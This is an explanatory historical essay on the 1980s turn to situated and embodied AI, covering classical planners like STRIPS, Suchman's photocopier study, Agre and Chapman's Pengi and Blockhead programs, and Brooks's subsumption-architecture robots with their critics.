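# Philip Agre, Rodney Brooks and the turn to situated and embodied AI

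## Planning in classical AI and Suchman's study of photocopier users

Situated and embodied AI is an approach to artificial intelligence that took shape in the second half of the 1980s. Its proponents held that intelligent behavior depends on an agent's continuous interaction with its surroundings, and they doubted that a machine could achieve it by reasoning over an internal description of those surroundings. Its early figures included Philip Agre and David Chapman, graduate students at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory who wrote a program that played a video game without computing a plan, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist on the faculty there who built mobile robots with no central model of the world. Another was Lucy Suchman, a doctoral student in anthropology at Berkeley who filmed people trying to use a photocopier while she was a research intern at Xerox's Palo Alto Research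 Center (PARC).

All four rejected the prevailing account of how an intelligent agent decides what to do. Classical symbolic AI explained intelligence as the manipulation of symbols that stand for things in the world. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, stated the strongest form of this claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a physical system that manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. This approach separated thinking from doing. A system first builds a world model, an internal description that it reasons about instead of its surroundings. It then computes a plan, a stored sequence of actions, and executes it much as a computer runs a program.

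### How a classical planner works

The standard teaching example is a table with three blocks. Block C sits on block A, and B stands beside them. The world model is a list of statements: ON(C,A), ON(A,TABLE), ON(B,TABLE). The goal is a tower, ON(A,B) and ON(B,C). The only action is PUT-ON(x,y), which moves block x onto y. It has preconditions (nothing may rest on x, and y must have room) and postconditions (x is now on y and no longer where it was). To predict what an action will do without moving any blocks, the planner deletes from its list the statements that the action would make false and adds those that it would make true.

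Chapman's *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1985) used this puzzle, known as the Sussman anomaly, to show why planning for several goals at once is hard. Putting B on C first traps A at the bottom of the pile, while clearing A and putting it on B first traps B under A. The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B, interrupting work on one goal to serve the other. Planners of the kind Chapman studied find this solution by fixing the order of steps only where one step would spoil another.

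The finished plan goes to a second program, the executive, which performs the steps and checks any conditions the plan specifies. If the executive runs into trouble, it returns control to the planner. Agre and Chapman (1988) wrote in *What are plans for?* that in this arrangement "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb."

The belief that people work this way too came from psychology. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described a plan as a hierarchy of instructions that controls the order of an organism's operations, "essentially the same as a program for a computer." Agre and Chapman traced the word "execution" in AI to this book and suspected that the word had done some harm. Because executing an order means carrying it out to the letter, researchers came to picture a plan as a nearly complete description of the action,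 and carrying it out as the easy part. Newell and Simon's work on problem solving, published in 1972, completed the model with the idea that acting means searching for a path from the present state to a desired one.

Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute began work on the robot Shakey in the mid-1960s, aiming to build a machine that could find its way through several rooms and move objects between them. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, the thesis behind her 1987 book, described how its programs divided the work. STRIPS, the planner, started from the goal, looked for an action that would achieve it, treated that action's preconditions as new goals, and so worked back to the present state. Another program, PLANEX, then supervised the execution. It assumed that each step had had its intended effect instead of monitoring the robot's actual movements, added a margin of error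 to the robot's estimated position, and called for a camera reading only when the accumulated error grew too large. In its cycle of sensing, modeling, planning and acting, Shakey therefore sensed its surroundings only at fairly long intervals. This was tolerable because the robot had few actions to choose from and its rooms held little besides walls and boxes.

### Four objections to plans as programs

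Agre and Chapman gave four reasons for doubting that this scheme could work outside such rooms.

Agre and Chapman argued that computing a plan is intractable, and they could cite theorems that Chapman published in a journal article in 1987. Chapman had wanted a planner as a component for another project and had tried to copy NOAH, then the leading program. After reading its description four times and making three misconceived attempts, he had a working planner but, he admitted, no idea why it worked. He therefore built a simpler planner, TWEAK, and proved that it finds a solution whenever one exists. But this required a notation for actions so restrictive that it could not represent most domains. Once the effects of an action may depend on the situation in which it occurs, even checking what will be true partway through a loosely ordered plan becomes intractable, and whether a plan exists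 becomes undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every case. Later researchers found an error in Chapman's analysis of what is *possibly* true under an unfinished plan, but it did not affect TWEAK's correctness. The intractability and undecidability results describe the worst case for planners meant to work in any domain, so little can be inferred from them about how often the hard cases arise, or about a planner built for one kind of task.

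The world also changes in ways that no planner predicts. In an example of Agre and Chapman's, someone goes to the kitchen for a pen. A planner can add a branch to the plan in case the door is shut. But there may also be a pen on a desk along the way, and nobody can write a branch for every such opportunity. The usual remedy was to let the executive fail and then plan again, which Agre and Chapman compared to "waiting for your car to hit something before bothering to change direction."

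A plan also has to be very detailed, because an executive with no understanding of its task needs everything spelled out. Designers hoped to avoid this with libraries of subplans, each guaranteed to produce a certain result, so that the planner could ignore how the subplan produced it. But a subplan that must work in all circumstances is very hard to write, and Agre and Chapman doubted that realistic tasks divide so cleanly. A small concrete fact can change the order in which one should pursue quite abstract goals.

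Finally, the executive must match the symbols to the objects. It can use PUT-ON(A,B) only if it can tell which block is A. This would be easy if every block carried a bar code, but suitcases at an airport and cars in a parking lot take work to tell apart, and almost any piece of knowledge may help. This objection seems the most serious of the four, because the blocks-world notation assumes the matching has already been done, and faster computers and longer plans do not change that. Pengi, Agre and Chapman's game-playing program, did not use fixed names of this kind.

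Apart from Chapman's theorems, Agre and Chapman's case against classical planning rested on argument and everyday examples. Suchman, who had introduced them to the sociology they drew on, supported hers with recordings of people using a photocopier.

### The photocopier study

Suchman recalled in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the 2007 second edition of her book, that the study began when Xerox's customer service managers came to PARC because buyers found a new, feature-rich copier "too complicated." The advertising had promised that they need only press a green button. Suchman watched new users in offices for about twenty hours and was as confused as they were, which convinced her that she needed video. She then persuaded her colleagues to install one of the machines at PARC and filmed their co-workers, who struggled with it despite their technical training. One recording of two men using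 the copier became known as "When User Hits Machine," and according to Duguid (2012), in *On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action*, one of them was Allen Newell.

Her colleagues meanwhile set out to use AI to fix the problem. Richard Fikes, who had earlier co-written STRIPS, designed their "expert help system", so the copier's theory of action came fairly directly from Shakey. A user began by answering questions on a display about the original document and the copies wanted. The system used the answers to select a plan, which it displayed as step-by-step instructions. Sensors detected certain physical changes, such as the closing of a cover. The last instruction on each display called for an action that the sensors could detect, and when they detected it, the system showed the next display.

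The program chose the display by working backward from the final step of the procedure to a requirement that the machine's current state did not meet. This let it skip instructions that users no longer needed when they repeated a job with the original already in place. But the design depended on ascribing a plan to the users from their initial answers and then interpreting each detected action as a step in that plan.

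Suchman filmed first-time users and encouraged them to work in pairs, because people sharing a task tell each other what they think is happening. She set out the transcripts in four columns. The first held the talk and actions that the machine could not detect, the second held the few actions that it could, the third held what the machine displayed in response, and the fourth held the designer's rationale for that response. Readers could see, line by line, where the users' interpretation of an event differed from the one built into the machine.

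Several pairs ran into the same breakdown while trying to make two-sided copies of a bound document. They followed the displayed instruction to open a hinged unit called the Bound Document Aid, and the sensors registered that it was open. The next instruction was to lay the document on the glass and slide the "document cover", a part inside the unit, to the left over it. The users overlooked this part, mistook the entire unit for the cover, and shut it.

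The columns differ from this point on. The plan required an open unit but the sensors detected a closed one, so the program returned to the earlier display with its instructions for opening the unit. Because the display changed after they acted, the users thought they had acted correctly. In one pair, a woman objected that she had not slid anything to the left but had "just banged it down," and they carried on anyway. They then discovered that they had already done what the instructions described.

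To get unstuck, some pairs went back to the description of the job, as if they had to enter it again. One pair decided that the copier was about to proceed by itself, and waited. When nothing happened, they concluded that the document was lying wrongly on the glass, but the copier had no sensor to detect this. Another pair solved the problem when they followed the instructions a second time and, while looking for something that would slide, found the real cover.

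When human instructors repeat an instruction, they are usually signaling that something went wrong, and they tend to rephrase it. On the copier, returning to an earlier step looked the same as moving on to a new one.

Errors could also go undetected by both users and machine. One pair who wanted four copies of a multi-page document loaded only the first page. The sensors registered a document, the machine made four copies of it, and the display reported success. One of them asked, "So it made four of the first?", which would have alerted any bystander who knew the machine. She took the page out and put in the second. Because the sensors still registered a document in the feeder, the program prompted them to remove it, and everything stopped.

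An engineer would naturally respond by adding a check for the number of pages. Suchman considered this and thought her point still held, because an observer learned what the users intended by listening to them, whereas a check covers only a misunderstanding that the designer has already imagined. Her argument is persuasive for a machine with few sensors. The recordings cannot show how far it applies to a machine that can watch its users and follow their speech. They also do not show how common such troubles were, since Suchman chose tasks she knew to be difficult and did not set out to measure frequencies. She later called the work "a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry" into how people follow instructions.

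### What Suchman concluded about plans

Suchman's conclusion concerned human action as well as copiers. She wrote that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it." She used "situated action" to mean action that is worked out in, and depends on, its particular circumstances. People use plans as resources when considering what to do and when explaining afterward what they did. Plans are vague because the details have to be settled at the time of acting, and she thought AI researchers were wrong to treat this vagueness as a defect to repair.

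For support, Suchman turned to ethnomethodology, the sociological study of how people produce and recognize order in everyday activity. Its founder, Harold Garfinkel, once asked students to write down a simple conversation on the left of a page and what the speakers had understood by it on the right. The more precision he demanded, the longer the task became, until the students said it was impossible. Suchman took this to show that the students were creating more to explain with each explanation, rather than retrieving a finished list of background assumptions. If so, nobody can complete a plan by writing in all of its assumptions.

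The videotapes cannot establish this broader thesis. They show that a program with a plan and a few sensor readings loses track of what people are doing, but not what was happening in the users' heads. A defender of the planning model could say that each user was revising an inner plan at every turn. Suchman answered that if one finds plans at every level of detail, the theory can no longer distinguish a deliberate act from an involuntary response. This is a fair objection to the loosest versions of the model, though a more careful version might withstand it.

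Suchman accepted that people plan, and she saw plans as resources. Agre and Chapman, who adopted this view, gave three people who did not know the area a one-sentence set of directions from Agre's Boston flat to the subway. The directions left out a fence that the walkers had to go around and named a street that had no sign at the crossing. All three arrived without difficulty, using the directions as a plan but working out on the spot what "the hill" and "the first right" referred to.

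Many readers nonetheless took Suchman for an opponent of planning, and the opening of her thesis gave them some reason to. It contrasts a European navigator, who charts a course and steers back toward it when he drifts off, with a navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk, who steers by wind, waves and stars and cannot describe his course in advance. She wrote that all situated action is essentially of the Trukese kind. Duguid observed that Simon and other AI theorists treated situated action as an alternative to planning, which allowed them to reply that people obviously do plan.

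In the 2007 edition, Suchman left the original text almost unchanged and added footnotes on wording that had proved misleading. She still held that prescriptive representations "presuppose contingent forms of action that they cannot fully specify." She now treated plans as one example of the ordering devices that people make and use. She traced the limits of human-machine communication to the user's and machine's unequal access to the unfolding situation.

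The book found more readers in human-computer interaction than in anthropology, which Suchman attributed partly to its marketing as computer science. Its unwelcome lesson for designers was that newcomers must work to understand an unfamiliar machine, however good its interface, and that companies buying equipment should allow for that work. Duguid also credits the study with helping to form computer-supported cooperative work, a field concerned with how groups use computers together, and with influencing research on workplaces. Julian Orr, for instance, found that Xerox's repair technicians improvised when their manuals were inadequate, while appearing to follow the instructions. Researchers shifted their attention from machines that would understand a solitary user toward tools for people who already work together. Duguid belonged to the same circle around PARC, so his is an insider's account.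 Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores's *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, published in 1986, also pushed designers in a similar direction.

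## Pengi: playing a video game without making a plan

Suchman filmed other people, whereas Agre mostly watched himself. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) recalled that as a graduate student he wanted real examples of planning, so he began filling a notebook with detailed accounts of his own day. For instance, he wrote about having trouble with silverware sliding into the garbage disposal while he washed dishes. He called any small trouble that recurs in a routine a "hassle", and then began noticing hassles in other activities. He and Chapman called this method "intermediation", because it worked best with names that were neither very concrete nor very abstract. Psychologists had long discredited introspection, which tries to observe mental processes, as a research method, but Agre considered his method different because he was recording what had happened at the sink.

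He kept this up for a couple of years, and the concepts he had learned in AI classes fitted his notes less and less. In his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) argued that everyday activity is almost wholly routine, even when something new is happening, and that people carry it out by continually deciding anew what to do. One person's anecdotes, picked because they seemed relevant to AI, are weak evidence for such a general claim. Agre told his readers that they did not have to believe the stories, which he meant as a source of designs that would then have to work.

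### A first attempt in the blocks world

Agre built his first program, RA (for "running arguments"), in 1984 and 1985. It controls a simulated hand that moves blocks on a table. Some of its rules propose actions and others raise objections, and the program takes an action if no objection to it stands. Ideally it would run all its rules from scratch at every tick of its clock, about ten times a second, so that each movement was based on a fresh assessment of the situation. But Agre estimated that a single pass would take about five minutes.

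His solution relied on activity being routine. Whenever a rule fires, RA records that these premises lead to that conclusion, in effect adding a gate to a logic circuit. RA never has to run the rule on those premises again, because the circuit delivers the conclusion almost at once. When Agre asked RA to put block B on block C, it ran 229 rules on the first tick, 8 on the second and none on the next three, while the hand moved down toward B. It ran another 89 when the hand touched the block, because that situation was new to it.

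RA had trouble reusing its reasoning about one block for another. After working out how to get the hand around block D, it had to repeat much of the reasoning for block C, because its records mentioned D by name. Agre traced this to RA's use of fixed names for objects, a practice it shared with nearly all planners. At every tick, RA's simulated perception supplied a complete world model with every block already labeled. He thought it was hard to see how odd this was in the blocks world, because its diagrams show the letters printed on the blocks.

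### The game and the program

Agre wanted the next program to make breakfast, but he and Chapman could not build an adequate simulator for it. Chapman suggested the arcade game Pengo and wrote most of the program that played it. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) described the program's behavior as "complex, apparently planful activity" that required no explicit model of the world.

In Pengo the player steers a penguin around a board of ice cubes while bees hunt it. A bee kills the penguin by stinging it or kicking an ice cube into it, and the penguin can fight back only by kicking ice cubes at the bees. A kicked cube slides in a straight line until it hits something. The bees tend to fly toward the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds, so a long sequence of moves seldom goes as planned. Agre held that the everyday world is mostly benign, remarking that "your breakfast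 is not out to kill you," so he took some time to accept the choice of game.

Pengi's visual system follows the vision researcher Shimon Ullman's theory that people answer questions about a scene with visual routines, which are sequences of simple operations such as picking out the one moving object or marking a place to return to. Pengi has about twenty such operations and six markers. One operation moves a marker to a moving object near the penguin, such as a bee, and the marker then travels with it. Another checks whether only empty space lies between two marked objects.

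The central system, which chooses the actions, consists of several hundred logic gates. The circuit is combinational, meaning that its output depends only on its present input, so it cannot store a plan or a world model. Its input includes the visual system's answers from both the current tick and the previous one, because otherwise it could not match each answer to its question. Apart from this short delay, Pengi's only memory is the positions of its markers. The motor system is just three wires that carry the joystick and button settings to the game.

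Pengi's visual operations looked up their answers in the game's own data instead of processing an image of the screen. Agre admitted that this shortcut "sweeps some important issues under the rug."

### Representing a bee without naming it

A classical program would call the bees BEE-34 and BEE-35 and store facts about each under its name. Pengi instead represents the-bee-I-am-chasing, which is whichever bee it is chasing at the moment. Agre and Chapman called this deictic representation, after the linguistic term for pointing words such as "this" and "that". Such a representation picks out a thing by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing. The hyphenated phrase is the designers' label and does not appear inside the machine. A particular bee is the-bee-I-am-chasing because a marker rests on it and the penguin's movements depend on that marker.

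If Pengi turns from one bee to another, the marker moves and the same gates keep working. A classical program achieves this generality with variables and machinery for matching them to named objects, which is hard to build from fixed wiring. Deictic representation does not need this machinery because it does not distinguish BEE-34 from BEE-35. With deictic representation, RA also would not have had to learn about C what it already knew about D.

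Pengi therefore cannot recognize a bee it has met before. If one bee were especially dangerous, the program could not remember which. Agre thought this a small loss and invited readers to pick out one monster in a video game and try to keep track of it, which he found almost impossible. He accepted that people need names for one another, but he thought proper names were part of language and too complicated to be a basic element of representation.

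Agre also found signs of deictic representation in people. Sitting outside a café, he once put his coffee mug on a newspaper to stop it from blowing away. When he later lifted the mug to drink, the paper blew away. By his account, the mug had two roles, the-cup-I-am-drinking-from and the paperweight, and he had not registered that one object filled both. The story is suggestive, but ordinary forgetfulness would explain it equally well.

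### How Pengi attacks a bee

In an ordinary attack, one marker stays on the penguin and another on the bee of most interest. A third moves among the moving objects, and when it lands on a bee closer to the penguin, the second marker jumps there. A fourth moves among nearby ice cubes to find one to kick. A cube is suitable if open space separates it from the bee, it is not already sliding, and the bee won't reach it before the penguin does. One part of the circuit then proposes moving into line with the cube, another approaching it, and another kicking it. The designers gave some proposals priority over others. Because the tests run continually, the attack stops as soon as the bee moves out of line.

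Agre and Chapman compared Pengi with a planner in a harder case, where no cube lines up with the bee. If the penguin kicks one cube to the right, the cube will slide into a second cube and stop directly above the bee. The penguin can then go to the top of the first cube and kick it down at the bee. A planner would produce a plan of four steps: go to the left side of the cube, kick it, go to the top, kick it again.

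Pengi may well make the same four moves. It finds out where the first cube would stop by using a visual operation that starts at the cube, crosses the empty space to its right and places a marker on the first object it meets. Pengi thus gets the answer by inspecting the board, whereas a planner would simulate the kick in its world model. Pengi's circuit is wired to send the penguin to kick the cube when it detects this arrangement.

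The programs differ most clearly at the last kick. The planner's executive kicks because it has reached step four, whereas Pengi kicks because an ice cube next to the penguin is in line with a bee and nothing is between them. Pengi keeps no record of having put the cube there, so it would also kick if another bee had put it there.

This lets Pengi take advantage of luck quickly. If a stray kick lines up a cube, Pengi can start at what would have been the third step of a plan. An executive's checks can show that the current plan is failing, but not that a different course has become better. Agre and Chapman reported that Pengi regularly abandoned one routine for another and combined routines in useful ways they had not anticipated. Agre estimated informally that Pengi played a little better than he did and won from time to time. Chapman, an expert at the game, used some tactics that were too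 subtle for them to describe and build into Pengi.

However, the two men had foreseen the two-cube trick and wired the circuit to perform it, so they had done much of the looking ahead themselves before the game began. Agre acknowledged that Pengi's tactics embodied its designers' understanding of how the game tends to unfold, but he would not call the circuit a plan, because using the word that broadly would make it nearly useless. He had a point about the word, but the comparison between Pengi and a planner is still uneven, because a planner is supposed to find such a trick itself, given only the rules and a goal.

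### Ginsberg's objection and Blockhead

In 1989 the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg argued in *AI Magazine* that Marcel Schoppers's "universal plans", which specify in advance what to do in every possible situation, would be too large to store. He extended the criticism to Pengi, which he considered an approximate universal plan. If a situation is a set of sensor readings, a universal plan is a table with one row for each possible set. Ten on/off sensors require 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, rows. Thirty require more than a billion, and a hundred require about 10<sup>30</sup>, more than any brain or computer could hold.

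Chapman (1989) replied in the same issue, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, that the calculation applies to arbitrary functions, whose rows are unrelated. The same reasoning would make vision impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and would also rule out business data processing. Real tasks have structure, in that many combinations of readings never occur and many others call for the same action, so a circuit can treat them alike. Chapman wrote that finding and using these regularities was most of the work of designing a system like Pengi.

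Chapman also pointed out that a universal plan responds only to the current readings, whereas Pengi's markers store information from one tick to the next. Pengi can therefore act differently on identical readings. He cited a result by the vision researcher John Tsotsos that purely bottom-up vision, with no stored state and no limits on the possible images, would need a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but that adding a little state makes the growth linear.

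Ginsberg had suggested that universal plans could not cope with stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman took a day to write Blockhead, which solves the slightly more general problem of copying whichever stack of blocks is farthest to the right. He demonstrated it on 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10<sup>56</sup> ways. Its central system has 152 gates and acts correctly in every arrangement.

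Blockhead starts by putting a marker on any block. It moves the marker down to the table and back up to the lowest block, then jumps it to the right until nothing is left in that direction. The marker is now at the bottom of the stack to copy. The program reads the letter there and finds another block with the same letter. If other blocks are piled on top, it moves them to the table one at a time, from the top down. It adds the freed block to the copy, moves the first marker up one block, and repeats the process until that marker is over empty space. The letters on the unwanted blocks do not affect what it does, so the number of ways to arrange them does not matter either.

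The visual system was partly fake. In principle it took an array of pixels as input, but it actually read the blocks' positions and letters directly from the simulator's data. The 152 gates make up only the central system, which stays small by relying on the visual system to find, say, a block marked "e" in a single operation. Chapman argued that human vision has all of Blockhead's basic operations except reading letters, and that colors could replace the letters. If he was right, a system can handle many arrangements of blocks without a large decision circuit, which answers Ginsberg. But Blockhead doesn't show how much computation it takes to find the right block in a real image.

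Chapman also rejected the common assumption that Pengi was "reactive". He and Agre had already complained that the phrase "reactive planning" was a contradiction in terms. The label "reactive" does miss part of what Pengi does, because Pengi works out where a cube will slide before kicking it, and its markers keep it occupied with one bee for a while. Agre added that Pengi spent at least as much time attacking as dealing with crises.

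Chapman thought the better criticisms were that Pengi was specific to one domain, did not improve with practice, and was blind to certain kinds of novel situation. He regarded these as limitations of the program, not of the research behind it, and hoped that a system able to learn new skills would overcome all three.

### Second thoughts and successors

Agre conceded in his thesis that Pengi, fixed in front of its screen, was "not truly in the world." By 1997 he had concluded that both of his programs, RA and Pengi, repeated confusions they were supposed to avoid. Each viewed its world from above, as if from infinitely far away, which made it seem natural for an agent to see everything at once. Pengi also had no body or real location, so any part of the board might matter at any time, and it was constantly rushing to put its few markers on the right objects. It could keep track of an individual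 bee only by following it across the screen, much as RA had relied on the names of blocks. Agre wrote that Pengi did not "provide the clear-cut alternative that we had hoped," although he did not consider either program a failure.

His criticism applies more to the game than to deictic representation itself. An agent with a body would sometimes turn away from the-bee-I-am-chasing and have to find it again. Pengi could always see the whole board, so it is not evidence of how well deictic representation would work for such an agent.

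Chapman's next program, Sonja, added language. *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (Chapman, 1990) describes how it plays Amazon, a game in which a warrior explores a dungeon, collects amulets and shoots monsters. Sonja can play alone at the level of a competent beginner, but it can also use instructions from a human adviser, an idea that grew out of Chapman and Agre's view of plans as a form of communication. In one example, the adviser tells it to "go in and get the amulet" when there are two amulets in a room and one outside. Sonja rules out the one outside, chooses the lower of the other two, and has to kill a ghost that blocks its way to the door. When told to use a knife, it checks what a knife could do at that point. There is no lock to open, so it throws the knife at a demon. When the adviser says "No, the other one!", it turns around and heads for the upper amulet.

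Sonja's central system was equivalent to about 7,000 gates, but its vision still relied on the simulator. In Chapman's account of deictic representation, an agent has to divide the world into objects for itself. He acknowledged that Sonja mostly avoided this, because the simulated machinery that separated objects from their background "cheats." Sonja also shared Pengi's three limitations. Chapman tried to build a program called WOMBAT that would acquire skills through experience, combining symbolic search with two learning methods in a game called Robots, but it did not work.

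Agre later studied the kind of stable surroundings that Pengo lacked. In *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), he and Ian Horswill, a computer scientist trained at the same laboratory, argued that an agent's environment includes the conventions people maintain in it, and that these conventions simplify the agent's decisions. For example, a cook who always puts finished dishes on one counter does not have to remember which dishes are finished. They applied the analysis to Toast, a simulated cook, and showed that versions of the program whose control structures seemed very different shared the same one. The versions differed in how they used the positions and states of objects to record the task's progress.

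## Brooks's robots: layered control without a central model

Pengi read the positions of bees and ice cubes from the game's data, but Brooks's robots had to rely on sonar, infrared and cameras in offices where people walked past and moved the furniture.

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, reviewed Shakey and two other early robots, the Stanford Cart and Toulouse's Hilare. All three were extremely slow, although they used the most powerful computers available and their builders had simplified the surroundings. Most of the computing went into perceiving the world and building a model of it, and little went into planning. The Cart lost track of its position when shadows moved with the sun. Brooks objected mainly to the model the planner needed, whereas Agre and Chapman had objected mainly to the plan.

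Brooks initially planned to use models. In February 1985, *A Mobile Robot Project* described a robot that would build maps and maintain explicit models of all its uncertainties. By September he had a new design, which he demonstrated on a simulated robot in an MIT memo and published as *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986).

Earlier builders had divided the work into sensing, mapping, planning, execution and motor control, so a robot could do nothing until all five parts existed. Brooks instead divided it into eight levels of competence, from lowest to highest: avoiding objects, wandering, exploring, building maps, noticing changes, identifying objects, making plans and revising them. He planned to build and debug a complete control system for the lowest level, never alter it again, and add each further level as a new layer on top. The upper levels, which resemble the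 aims of classical AI, would come last.

### How the layers share control

Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture. Each layer is a network of small finite state machines. Each machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, and it changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The messages are small numbers sent over fixed wires. The machines share no memory, and a new message overwrites the last one even if the receiver has not yet used it.

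A newer layer can interfere with an older one in two ways. Suppression replaces a message entering a machine with one from the newer layer, which the machine processes like any other input. Inhibition blocks a message leaving a machine.

Both effects soon wear off. In the version Brooks (1990) described in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, they last two clock ticks, each 0.04 seconds long on most of his robots. A layer therefore has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stalls, the older layer takes over again in about a tenth of a second.

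### Allen's three layers

Allen, the first robot, had a set of sonar sensors and could estimate how far it had moved from the turning of its wheels. Its lowest layer kept it away from obstacles. This layer treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away from the object, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the distance to object *i* and *u<sub>i</sub>* is an arrow of length 1 pointing toward it, the total force is

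F = −Σ *u<sub>i</sub>* / *d<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>

and the robot moves in the direction of F if F exceeds a threshold.

Suppose one sonar detects an object 1 meter ahead, another detects one 2 meters to the left, and the threshold is 1. The object ahead pushes the robot backward with a force of 1/1<sup>2</sup> = 1, and the object on the left pushes it to the right with a force of 1/2<sup>2</sup> = 0.25. The total force is √(1<sup>2</sup> + 0.25<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 1.03, just above the threshold, so Allen retreats, heading about 14 degrees to the right of straight back. If the object ahead were also 2 meters away, the total would be only 0.35 and Allen would stay still. Forces from opposite sides cancel, so Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurry away. A separate reflex stopped Allen if something was right in front of it while it was moving forward.

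The wandering layer chose a random heading about every ten seconds and added it to the forces from the obstacles. In the example, a pull of strength 1 to the left would leave a net force of 0.75 to the left and 1 backward, so Allen would head about 37 degrees to the left of straight back. The wandering layer used suppression to replace the avoidance layer's heading with this combined one.

The exploring layer used the sonars to pick out a distant place and steered the robot toward it, suppressing the random headings. Obstacles still diverted the robot, so the layer measured how far the wheels had taken it and sent corrections.

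### Herbert, Genghis and Toto

The robot Herbert was built to collect empty soda cans from people's desks. Jonathan Connell, the student who programmed it, reported in *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989) that it ran more than 40 behaviors on 24 small processors. No behavior sent messages to another or stored information for longer than three seconds. Each used sensor readings to produce a command, and a fixed priority order determined which command reached the motors.

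Herbert's behaviors coordinated through their effects on the world. One used a laser range finder to spot something shaped like a can and drove the robot until its arm was in line with the object. The behaviors that controlled the arm monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped, without any signal from the first behavior. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and the arm then pulled back. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

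Herbert found its way home using rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left." It had one set of rules for when its fingers were apart and another for when they were holding a can. It had no map, though an observer might think it was following one.

The evidence on how reliably Herbert worked is mixed. Brooks reported tens of successful trials at finding cans, more than 100 pickups and many hours of navigation, but only one run in which the robot did all of these together. He blamed the hardware, because Herbert's chips worked loose in their sockets about every 15 minutes at best. In *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), Erann Gat, a roboticist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who had developed a rival approach, called Herbert "very unreliable" and found no record of a complete retrieval without a flaw. The two accounts are compatible if the single complete run was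 imperfect. Neither Brooks nor Gat gave a success rate for the whole task. Herbert showed that behaviors can produce a long, purposeful sequence of actions without exchanging messages, but not that they can do so dependably.

Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing 1 kilogram, applied the same idea to walking. Its first layers let it stand up and then walk without sensing anything. Later layers used force sensors to adapt to rough ground, whiskers to lift its feet over obstacles, and heat sensors to follow people. No part of the program tracked the position of the body, or even of a whole leg, because different parts of the network controlled the motors on each leg. According to Brooks, each new ability only required adding to the network, without changing what was already there.

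Toto is the most important of these robots for Brooks's views on representation, because it built a map. Maja Mataric, a student in his group, gave it a pool of small, identical networks. When Toto detected a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, an unused network began to represent it and formed links to the networks for neighboring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a user activated the network for the destination. The activation spread along the links, adding up distances, until it reached the network for Toto's current position and indicated which way to go. This calculation continued as Toto moved, so it never stored a complete route. Mataric later added expectations about what should come next, which let Toto recover after getting lost.

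The laboratory also worked on finding things in real camera images, a problem that Pengi avoided. Ian Horswill and Brooks combined two unreliable visual routines to make a robot follow moving objects. One tracked a blob in the image but often lost it, while the other detected motion but produced many false signals when the robot itself was moving. By switching between them, the robot followed a trash can on a string and a pink plastic flamingo. As in Pengi, nothing in the program identified a particular object.

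### What Brooks claimed about representation

Brooks summed up his approach in the slogan "the world is its own best model." The world is always up to date and contains every detail, he argued, so a robot does better to sense it often than to maintain a copy. Many readers thought he ruled out all internal representation, which he denied. He rejected central models of the world, explicit representations of goals, and symbols that a program can move around and combine. He accepted that a robot can remember things and have partial models suited to particular tasks, and gave Toto's map as an example.

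This position is easier to defend than the slogan, but it is also closer to classical AI. Toto's map served the usual purposes of a map, but it was unusual in that no separate program read it. The networks that stored the landmarks also computed the route.

Gat pointed out a weakness in the slogan. A robot can perceive the world only through its sensors, and a sonar pulse that hits a smooth wall at an angle sometimes bounces away and never returns, so the wall seems to vanish. A robot that remembers detecting the wall a moment ago will do better than one that relies only on its latest reading. Brooks's position allows for such a memory, but the slogan gives no guidance on when a robot should trust memory over its sensors.

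Brooks also claimed that this approach could eventually account for all of human intelligence. He based this on the timescale of evolution. Insects appeared about 450 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks inferred that reasoning and language must be "rather simple" once a creature can move about and sense its surroundings. But evolution has no goals, so the time reasoning took to evolve is weak evidence of how difficult it is to build. Brooks considered the opposite reading, that progress became fast because symbols were the key invention, but rejected it because robots that relied on symbols had performed worse than his.

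### Kirsh's objection

The philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh wrote the most detailed early reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). He accepted that people can do a surprising amount without thinking ahead. In a jigsaw puzzle, for instance, people can see from the shapes on the table whether a piece fits, and a correct move never spoils a later one. He also noted that signals in Brooks's robots varied with features of the world, so by some definitions the robots already had representations.

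Kirsh thought the real question was whether Brooks's robots could manage without concepts. By concepts he meant the ability to recognize that different things share a property, or that something is the same thing seen before, and to use that recognition in new combinations of thought. He argued that a creature without concepts would struggle with tasks where its present surroundings don't determine what to do, such as predicting what others will do, preparing for events it cannot yet sense, following a new recipe, solving problems like fitting a pot into a full refrigerator, and using language creatively. A robot like Herbert might manage the pouring and stirring needed to make tea for guests, but the task also requires working out how many cups to bring.

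Learning raised a further difficulty. A controller that recognizes a Coke can by its red streak and shiny surface will not help a robot pick up a coffee cup. To transfer the skill, the robot needs a description that fits both objects. Kirsh concluded that any plausible household robot would need symbolic representations at least some of the time.

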